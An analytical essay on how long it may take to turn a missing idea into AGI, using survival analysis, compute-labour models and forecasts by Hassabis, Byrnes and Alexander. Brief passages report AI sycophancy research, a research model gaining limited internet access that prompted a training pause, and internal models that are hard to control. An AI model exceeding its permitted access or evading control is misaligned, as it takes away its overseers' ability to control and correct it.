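Survival analysis corrects for right truncation by including unfinished cases, which statisticians call censored. Doctors use the method to study how long patients live when many are still alive at the end of a trial. An idea from 2010 that has not matured by 2026 goes into the calculation as "more than 16 years".

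The Kaplan–Meier estimator works through the ages at which ideas mature. At each age it takes the number of ideas still waiting, n, and the number that mature, d. The share of ideas still waiting after age t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …,

with one term for each age up to t. In the example, all 450 ideas have a record of at least five years, and 225 mature at that age, so S falls to 0.5. Only the ideas from 1996 or earlier have a 30-year record. Of those, 100 are still waiting just before age 30 and all of them mature, so S falls to zero. The estimator correctly finds that half the ideas take 5 years and half take 30.

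It is also a fair test of whether ideas are maturing faster. In the example, 50% of the ideas in both the older and the newer group mature within five years, so the pace has not changed. If 80% of the newer ideas had matured in that time, that would be a real acceleration.

When unfinished cases are missing from the records, researchers can estimate how many there are. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) describes a method that takes the share of long delays from older groups with complete records and applies it to newer ones. In the example, half of the older ideas took 30 years, so if 125 newer ideas have matured, researchers would expect another 125 to follow. But this assumes that delays have not changed, which people disagree about in AI, and settling that disagreement requires a list that includes the unfinished ideas.

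Researchers have to select the ideas for such a list by whether they looked promising when they were new, as with Ioannidis's 101 articles. For AI, the list could be every paper at the main conferences in certain years that proposed a new method and reported a gain. Researchers would set rules beforehand for giving each entry an idea date and, if the idea got that far, dates for its demonstration, first product and mass use. Ideas that have not advanced would stay on the list, and if some never mature, the curve levels off above zero.

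Leaving out unfinished cases can change a result substantially. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) studied how long lines of code last in 120 software projects. One analysis covered only the lines that programmers had already removed, which excluded three-quarters of the sample, and it found that one of 15 features had a significant effect on a line's lifetime. A survival model that used all the lines, including those still in place, found six such features.

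Gurov's mistakes show what else could go wrong with a list of AI ideas. Once a programmer rewrites a line, nobody can remove the original, but Gurov's software kept counting such lines as survivors for about three years on average. An AI method that loses out to a rival raises a similar question, because its developers may have stopped work on it without showing that it could not succeed. Gurov also treated lines from the same project as independent, although projects often remove many lines at once. Correcting this made the error ranges 2.4 to 19 times as wide.

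The AI cases are not independent either. Vision, speech, translation and game-playing programs all benefited from the same GPUs and the same revival of deep networks around 2012. The rows in the table therefore provide less evidence than seven separate inventions would, and a shortage of fast chips may explain several of the long waits.

### Dating a breakthrough as it happens

Hindsight would distort the figures less if people could date breakthroughs as they happened. Citations are of limited help. In 2015, *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* noted that the citation models of the time could not predict which neglected papers would later become important. It also found that the most extreme cases of neglected papers were recognized outside their original discipline, much as backpropagation was when it moved from control theory to neural networks.

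Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026), in *Citations Are Late*, tested whether the text of papers shows a change sooner. They used a language model to classify tens of thousands of papers by whether the title and abstract assumed that the field's usual method was necessary, argued against that method, or reported its limits. They then calculated each group's quarterly share of papers. They counted a shift as detected when a share stayed more than two standard deviations above its earlier average for two quarters in a row.

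For the change from hand-designed image features to deep networks, the share of papers that argued against the old approach crossed this threshold in the first quarter of 2013, one quarter after AlexNet. The researchers compared this with a version of the CD index that needs five years of later citations, and so could not have registered AlexNet until the end of 2017. The text-based measure therefore showed the change 19 quarters earlier than the index could have, but only after the breakthrough had happened.

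For the change from recurrent networks to transformers, the text signal came in early 2016, five quarters before the transformer paper. The signal was a jump in the share of papers that assumed recurrent networks, from about 20% to about 60%. The measures of criticism and reported limits never crossed the threshold. Somebody following these figures in 2016 would have seen recurrent networks taking over the field, with no clear sign that something was about to replace them.

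The study's control for vision was also weak. The researchers ran the same measures on vision papers about topics that should not have been affected, such as datasets and classical geometry, to check that the signal was not just a general change in how people write. But deep learning had spread so widely that these papers also began to criticise hand-designed features, and the researchers call the control "contaminated". Criticism in the control papers crossed the threshold almost five years later than in the main group, but reports of the old method's limits crossed it only one year later. The control for the language papers stayed below the threshold throughout.

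Both changes were already famous when the researchers chose them, and the language model that labelled the papers was trained after both had happened. The model had to quote evidence from each abstract, which limits hindsight but can't remove it. Someone using the method today would also have to decide which assumption to watch. When the researchers grouped the assumptions in the language papers without naming recurrent networks in advance, the belief that recurrence was necessary ranked only 11th of 16 by size.

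The method could still help to set demonstration dates, since vision researchers responded to AlexNet in their papers within months. Idea dates are harder to set, because a single paper on diffusion models in 2015 would have barely changed a quarterly average.

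## Whether more compute, money and researchers shorten the wait

In late 2026, AI companies have far more chips, money and staff than the designers of the transformer had in 2017. If somebody published the missing idea tomorrow, these resources would help most with engineering. They may help less with finding the idea. A company with a working system might also decide it was too dangerous to release.

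### Chips, money and staff in late 2026

Computing capacity is still growing fast, though more slowly than just after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The record size for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. This also matters because it is easier to train a model when the chips are in one place.

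In September 2024, the largest known AI computing cluster had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that can each do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. The field took 35 months to get from the transformer to GPT-3, but with its chips running at 40% of that speed, this cluster could do the 3.1 × 10²³ operations needed to train GPT-3 in a little over two hours.

Money is also plentiful. Epoch AI (2026) put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) counts about $800 billion in commitments to buy compute.

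Computing capacity may not keep growing at its current rate until the missing idea arrives. The industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that speeding up the production of computing capacity would require dramatic economic changes. If the idea is published in 2035, there will probably still be more chips than there are today.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. These counts include sales and support staff, and Epoch AI found that a recent rise in job advertisements was especially concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI. The number of researchers may therefore be growing more slowly than the total.

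### From publication to leading models

Some recent methods that ran on existing chips went from publication to a released model quickly. Delta-rule layers took about a year once researchers could train them efficiently, and trained reasoning took two and a half years.

New number formats, which set how many bits a chip uses to store each number, have taken longer. Shorter formats allow more calculations per second, but only on chips with circuits designed for them. In past cycles, new formats took three to four years to come into widespread use, according to Epoch AI. The other two figures measure the time to a first model, so they aren't strictly comparable with this one. Those two also leave out any method from the same years that hasn't yet been used in a model.

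A sceptic can object that today's chips and software suit transformers in particular, and that a different method could run into new obstacles. Anyone who thought in 2020 that the computing infrastructure behind web search would make language models easy to build would have been wrong.

People who expect a short wait reply that much of the tooling is general-purpose. Any large computation needs software to divide the work among thousands of machines, save its progress and restart after a failure, and that software is much better than it was in 2018. Google's JAX, a library written for machine learning, also runs calculations that don't involve neural networks.

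The extra compute, money and researchers have probably cut engineering time a great deal for ideas close to deep learning and much less for others. A new kind of neural network could use nearly all the existing hardware and software, though it might need reworking first, as DeltaNet did. A method that did not rely on matrix multiplication could still use the cloud servers and the software that manages them, but it would lose most of the advantage of the chips.

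### Ideas that get harder to find

Hiring more researchers does not necessarily speed up discovery. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared the pace of progress in several industries with the number of people working on it. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at a steady pace, as Moore's law predicts, only because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

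AI may follow the same pattern. Cunningham and colleagues assume, in a rough calculation, that AI methods become three times as efficient each year and that research effort (staff and computing together) also triples each year. If they are right, the enormous growth of AI companies has only kept progress steady. In their model, if research effort grew only 1.5-fold a year, efficiency gains would eventually slow to about the same rate.

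The chip figure describes improvements along a single path, where people take the easy steps first. A new paradigm could open up new easy steps, but somebody has to find it first, and there is no trend line for such discoveries.

### Researchers without enough compute

Extra researchers also need something to run their experiments on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how much this matters. In their model, the quality of AI methods, A, improves at the rate

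θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

K is the compute available for research, L is research labour, human or AI, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, the same effort produces smaller percentage gains as methods improve, as Bloom's group found for chips. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort.

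The function F combines compute and labour:

F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here γ sets the relative importance of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).) Suppose a company starts with one unit of each, γ is 0.5, and the company then gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute:

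| Elasticity σ | Research effort after 100 times the labour | Most that any amount of labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is high, clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments or choosing them more carefully. If it is low, even a million brilliant researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

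To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between compute and employees from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58.

A different version of the model produced the opposite result. It counted how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, rather than its raw compute. If research compute grows tenfold but so does the compute needed to train the largest model, the company can't run any more of these experiments than before. In this version σ was about zero, which would mean extra researchers don't help without more large experiments.

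Neither estimate is reliable, because both rest on only 27 observations and the economists had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over the decade could distort them badly. The second estimate is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a fixed ratio means that the number of large experiments never changed.

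Whether more resources shorten the wait for a missing idea probably depends on how large an experiment must be before the idea shows promise. An idea that works in small tests, as diffusion did, needs few chips, while one that works only at large scale may need a much bigger test.

More compute could also make scale-dependent ideas easier to notice. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one, and researchers could hardly miss that advantage. If the missing idea is scale-dependent, researchers with bigger computers need less judgement to recognise it.

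### What AI adds to research

AI systems now do some of the research themselves, with their clearest successes in mathematics. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Some of the solutions contain new ideas, so it is hard to argue that AI can only recombine what people already know. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said OpenAI's proof of it introduces a completely new construction.

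Mathematicians had already stated those problems precisely, though, and they can check a proof line by line. Nobody has stated a problem whose solution would be the missing idea for AGI. If an AI system proposed a new way of learning, researchers would have to train models, possibly very large ones, to find out whether it worked.

Research on AI itself is a closer test. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But the agents had a score to improve and could test each idea with few resources. This is good evidence that AI can speed up engineering once a method exists, and weaker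 evidence that it can work out which problem needs solving.

AI systems have done poorly at judging untested ideas. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, guessing would often score five percentage points above or below 50%, so 60% is only modest evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

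Poor judgement matters a lot when each experiment occupies a data centre, but less when experiments need so little compute that a system can try every idea. The proposals in *TASTE* were also about safety, so a model could be better or worse at picking out a promising new design than at judging those proposals.

OpenAI divides the work in a similar way, with people still setting the priorities and deciding which ideas to pursue. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, though this doesn't measure how much they discover.

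AI progress could even feed on itself, with each model speeding up work on the next even if staff and compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive during a period when the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), below the 15% needed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high.

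The conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions. The 15% threshold is based on methods becoming three times as efficient each year. With Anson Ho's best guess of about tenfold, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, so 9% would be enough. If the engineers were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% a point, which is below both thresholds.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow progress from broad progress. AI agents could become excellent at improving benchmark scores but remain less useful for major breakthroughs, such as a model that learns efficiently in an unfamiliar setting. Narrow work could still lead to a breakthrough by accident, since a system might find a better way of learning while raising a score. On the evidence so far, AI has shortened engineering more than the search for a new paradigm.

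### Money crowding into one approach

Extra money helps discovery only if some of it reaches people who are trying something different. Richard Sutton, who developed the theory of temporal-difference learning, has said that fundamental AI research is hard to fund. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about herding, where researchers crowd into the same ideas.

The companies have good financial reasons to stay with what works. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic has to pay for its $800 billion of compute by selling language models or by persuading investors that those sales will come, so using many of its chips for an unproven AI design would be a large gamble. High salaries at such companies may also attract people who would otherwise work on alternatives.

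Unfashionable ideas can receive more money even as their share of a field's funding shrinks, if total funding grows enough. Half of a $1 billion annual budget is $500 million, while 2% of a $100 billion budget is $2 billion. It is unclear whether spending on alternatives to language models has risen or fallen, and some of the money that reaches researchers goes to projects close to the main approach.

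Early work on a new idea often costs little anyway, as it did with diffusion models. Yang and colleagues made DeltaNet practical at the height of the transformer boom, but they were improving a part that could fit into existing models. Fewer people are naturally inclined to support an idea that would replace those models.

Concentration in a few rich companies probably lengthens the wait for a first convincing demonstration but shortens the wait after it. These companies watch each other closely and can move money very quickly once an idea produces a striking result. Google bought Hinton's small company within months of AlexNet, and rivals had their own reasoning models within months of o1.

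### Working systems that stay inside the company

In most of the cases since 2012, companies released a new method soon after it worked, though that may be changing. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Together the pauses added less than a month, which hardly affects a wait measured in years.

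New reviews could have a more lasting effect. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes one review a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company now also prepares safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. How much time these steps add will depend on how often a model fails.

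Some models may never be released. Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them hard to control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

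Competition discourages companies from slowing down. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing indicates that the company will not slow the development of leading models unless other companies do too. A company that holds back a model also gives up income it needs to pay for its chips.

If companies hold back their best systems, the date of the first product becomes a worse guide to when a method started to work. AGI could exist for months or years while the public used something weaker, and outsiders who judged progress by the products on sale would overestimate how long the engineering took. Meanwhile, the developers could use the system for their own research, as they already do with their coding agents.

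## Estimates of the wait if AGI needs a new idea

Guesses for how long engineers would need to turn a missing idea into AGI range from a few weeks to more than a decade. Some people who believe an idea is missing still expect AGI within a few years.

### Who thinks an idea is missing

Yann LeCun is probably the best-known believer that AGI needs a new idea. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he said the next breakthrough would come from world models, not language models, according to ITHome's *“AI Godfather” Yann LeCun* (2026). A world model learns how its surroundings behave and predicts the results of an action. LeCun accepts that language models are excellent at programming and mathematics. But a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, and nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to build world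 models at his own company, AMI, because he considers language models a dead end.

LeCun published his plan in 2022, and in 2024 he thought it would take "at least a decade and probably much more" to reach human-level AI. Richard Sutton also published a different plan in 2022. In 2024 he gave a 25% chance that researchers would understand intelligence by 2030, though it is unclear whether he meant they would also have built AGI.

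People who think AGI needs a new idea disagree about how much has to change. According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun thinks the first AGI could still use deep learning, while Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, expects deep learning combined with something else. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a learning algorithm like the brain's. LeCun's version could probably reuse more of today's chips and software than Marcus's.

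Other people doubt that AGI needs a new idea. *Hassabis Changes His Tune on AGI* (Cheng, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying on September 3, 2026 that humanity had already entered the AGI era. Byrnes estimated in 2025 that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance thought language models were on a continuous path to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. By another count from that year, about three-quarters of AI experts doubted that scaling up language models would lead to AGI. The two figures cover different groups, and they don't necessarily conflict, because someone can think that scaling alone will fail but that scaling plus refinements, such as the training behind reasoning models, will succeed.

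### Hassabis's shrinking forecast

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has held that AGI is close but still needs new ideas. In a podcast recorded at Davos in January 2026, he said AGI needed one or two more breakthroughs, according to the summary *Demis Hassabis* (2026). *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* names two from another podcast: world models and continual learning, the ability to learn all the time instead of only when developers run a new round of training.

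His forecasts have shortened quickly:

| Date | Forecast for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2025 | perhaps a 50% chance within five to ten years |
| April 2026 | a very good chance within five years |
| May 2026 | around 2030, possibly 2029 |
| June 2026 | three to five years, give or take a year |
| October 2026 | two to three years |

The April and June figures appear in The Paper's *From “Three to Five Years” to “Two to Three Years”* (2026), a Chinese news report. The last figure comes from an interview with Ben Cohen of the Wall Street Journal, in which Hassabis said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala (2026) warns in *'It's Soon'* that other outlets give different figures for early 2026, some longer, so the decline may have been less steady than the table suggests.

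Hassabis has shortened his estimate of the wait without lowering his standard for AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. As one test, he has proposed training a system only on knowledge from before 1912 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein did in 1915. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he attributed his forecast to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and pointed to the progress of AI agents.

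If AGI still needs one or two breakthroughs, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years has to cover both discovery and engineering. For trained reasoning, engineering alone took two and a half years. His forecast therefore makes most sense if he thinks the breakthroughs are nearly finished, or no longer thinks they need to be large. As a leader of a company trying to build AGI, he may know about unpublished results, but he also has reasons to sound confident.

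### Seven years from paper to AGI

In October 2025, Byrnes argued with a sceptic on an online forum about how long the engineering would take. The sceptic put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well below 0.1%, and wrote that even if somebody soon found the paradigm that would replace language models, it was "extremely unlikely" to get from conception to working AGI within seven years.

Byrnes replied with the history of language models. In 2018 the approach was an obscure paper or two, and the best AI could not pass a science test for 13-year-olds. Seven years later, companies had put hundreds of billions of dollars into it, and models were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who had predicted this in 2018 would have sounded absurd. Byrnes did not claim the next paradigm would move as fast, but he thought even odds were a more sensible starting point than a chance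 below 10%.

The sceptic pointed out that language models had not become AGI in those seven years. Most people who expected them to get there thought it would take another two to seven years, or nine to 14 in total. Even Hassabis's October forecast puts AGI in 2028 or 2029, ten or eleven years after 2018. Language models show that a paradigm can go from obscure to enormously useful in seven years, but not that it can reach AGI in that time.

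The sceptic offered other comparisons, including the four decades from Linnainmaa's thesis to AlexNet and the 73 years from the first model neurons to AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol. LeCun's estimate implied at least 12 years from his 2022 paper to human-level AI. The sceptic admitted that perhaps none of these was a good guide, and that "extremely unlikely" expressed an intuition.

Byrnes then distinguished a method's first obscure paper from its last, after which the results are too impressive to ignore. He agreed that getting from the first to superintelligence takes far more than seven years, but his claim was about the time after the last. The two can be many years apart, as with Google's neural translator, which came 19 years after the first obscure papers on the method but only about two years after the last.

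This distinction explains how the two sides could draw opposite conclusions from the same history. But the total wait is shorter only if the right method has already been through most of its obscure years. Byrnes thinks this is quite possible, since many research groups have worked on unfashionable approaches for decades. If nobody has written the first paper yet, those obscure years are still ahead.

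Some of the sceptic's evidence is now out of date. In the same discussion, the sceptic argued that language models only helped mathematicians to search the literature, and said a model would have had a novel idea if it read the literature and produced new proofs on request. AI has since produced proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. The sceptic also cited a failed prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He was wrong about code in general, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

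Other parts of the sceptic's case have held up better. Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists by 2021, and it did not. The sceptic mainly complained that AI needs far more examples than people do and copes badly with unfamiliar situations. New proofs are not evidence against this, because a model can practise on millions of mathematical problems before it is given a new one. LeCun made the same complaint a year later with his comparison to the teenage driver.

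### Byrnes's two years

Byrnes's own estimate is much shorter than he needed for that argument. He thinks a new paradigm could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most, and perhaps within a single training run. He guesses that once the paradigm was clearly relevant to AGI, the remaining research would take between zero and 30 person-years. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He says the *AI 2027* scenario, which assumes that language models lead to superintelligence, involves millions of person-years of research over the same stretch.

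The estimate rests on four premises:

1. Intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered. Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and one design was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets.
2. Language models lack this core. They become useful early because they imitate human text, but he thinks imitation makes it hard to go far beyond what people already know.
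3. A brain-like system would have to work its way up from nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. By the time it could do anything that language models could not, its developers would have finished most of the work. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player was hard, but getting it from there to far above any human took little extra effort.
4. Training would need very little compute. Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU could be enough, and that a run would take a couple of weeks.

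The fourth premise would remove the usual reasons for delay. A company could try an improvement without first building data centres or raising money, and it could run many experiments at once. Byrnes bases the premise on his own reading of how the brain works, and accepts that other people's estimates of the brain's computing needs vary enormously.

One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake. But he notes that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. The comparison still holds after the 2026 proof, because even a short proof can take generations to find. But the proof casts doubt on another of his claims, that language models would remain research aids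 like search engines and programming tools. If they can prove the Riemann hypothesis, they might also help find the missing idea sooner than he assumed.

A second objection comes from an argument associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Computers can run faster than brains and copy what they have learned. Developers could use those advantages to offset a half-finished system's weaknesses, so it would become useful well before it was as capable as a person. The world would then see years of gradual progress. Byrnes replies that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that is slow to remove, and he cannot think of one that would let a system do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence.

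That reply is weak, because researchers have often failed to see the next bottleneck. Capsule networks stalled after their success with handwritten digits, and it took about two decades to get from TD-Gammon to a program that could learn a range of video games. Byrnes could answer that neither system came close to general intelligence, so neither had reached the point where his two years begin. If so, no past case can test his estimate, which would depend almost entirely on whether he is right about the brain. The AlphaZero comparison is also weak because a program can practise Go millions of times but can't practise running a company that way.

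Even if Byrnes is right about the two years, AGI may not be near. He guessed it would arrive "probably 5–25 years" from 2025, with nearly all of that time spent waiting for the paradigm to become relevant. Impressive early products would give people very little warning.

### A wait calculated from the last breakthrough

Scott Alexander estimated the discovery time in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about that long again. Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so he expects the next idea of that size in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three.

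These numbers follow from one assumption, that today is a random moment between two breakthroughs. Let a be the number of years since the last one, and f the fraction of the whole interval that has passed. If f is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the whole interval is a/f years and the remaining wait is a/f − a. That is longer than t only if f is below a/(a + t), so

P(wait > t) = a/(a + t).

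With a = 9, the chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%. The chance falls to 9/18, or 50%, for more than nine years and to 9/90, or 10%, for more than 81 years.

The result depends heavily on which past idea counts as comparable. Alexander's list of landmarks includes these four:

| Last comparable idea | a | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
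| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | about 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

The first row fits the view that AGI needs only another refinement like trained reasoning. LeCun's view fits the second row, and Marcus's is closer to the third. Which row is right depends on what today's models lack, which the formula doesn't measure.

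The formula also uses no information about AI except one date. Somebody who used it in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer networks on Alexander's list, would have calculated the same median wait of nine years. Modern deep learning came 34 years later. The formula gives a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so this case does not refute it, but it shows that the wait can be much longer than the median.

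Alexander thinks the rule probably overstates the wait. Ideas may get harder to find, but he expects the growing number of researchers to make up for that, and AI to add to their efforts. Bloom and colleagues' work on chips supports the claim that ideas get harder to find, but the extra researchers in that field did not speed up progress.

### Adding engineering time and further ideas

If engineering takes L years, the idea has to arrive within 10 − L years for AGI to exist within ten. The chance of that is

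(10 − L)/(a + 10 − L).

| Engineering time L | a = 2 | a = 9 | a = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 83% | 53% | 38% |
| 2 years | 80% | 47% | 33% |
| 5 years | 71% | 36% | 24% |
| 7 years | 60% | 25% | 16% |

A two-year wait is Byrnes's upper limit, and a five-year wait is roughly the time from the transformer to ChatGPT. Alexander would choose less than five years because he thinks companies would not have to repeat the scaling-up. The sceptic in the 2025 exchange thought seven years was far too short, which would put the chance in the middle column below 25%. Brooks's scale allows at least ten years for an idea just to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, which makes the chance zero.

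These figures all assume that one idea is enough. Hassabis named two missing abilities, and each may need its own breakthrough. If researchers search for both ideas at the same time, and each search has a 53% chance of success within ten years, the chance of finding both is 28% (0.53²). If they can't start the second search until the first succeeds, the chance falls to about 20%. If engineering takes another five years after the second discovery, those figures fall to 13% and 8%. However, the searches may not be independent, because one discovery could make the other easier, or a single method might provide both abilities.

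The wait depends on what the missing idea does as well as its size. The formula estimates the wait for a large idea, but that idea might not be the one AGI needs. For example, the next advance as important as the transformer might make models much cheaper to run without making them any better at learning from a few examples.

Alexander also has an argument for a much shorter delay. He thinks new paradigms have mattered in the past because they let scaling continue after an old method stopped improving. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out proposals they already have, and then progress at the old rate. This could happen if one of those proposals works at large scale with little adjustment. But DeltaNet took three years to become practical even though it fitted into existing models, which is a reason not to count on this.

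The tables also assume that AGI needs a new idea. Someone who gives today's methods a 50% chance of reaching AGI within ten years, and otherwise accepts the 36% in the table, should put the total chance at 68% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36). Someone who gives today's methods no chance should keep the 36%.
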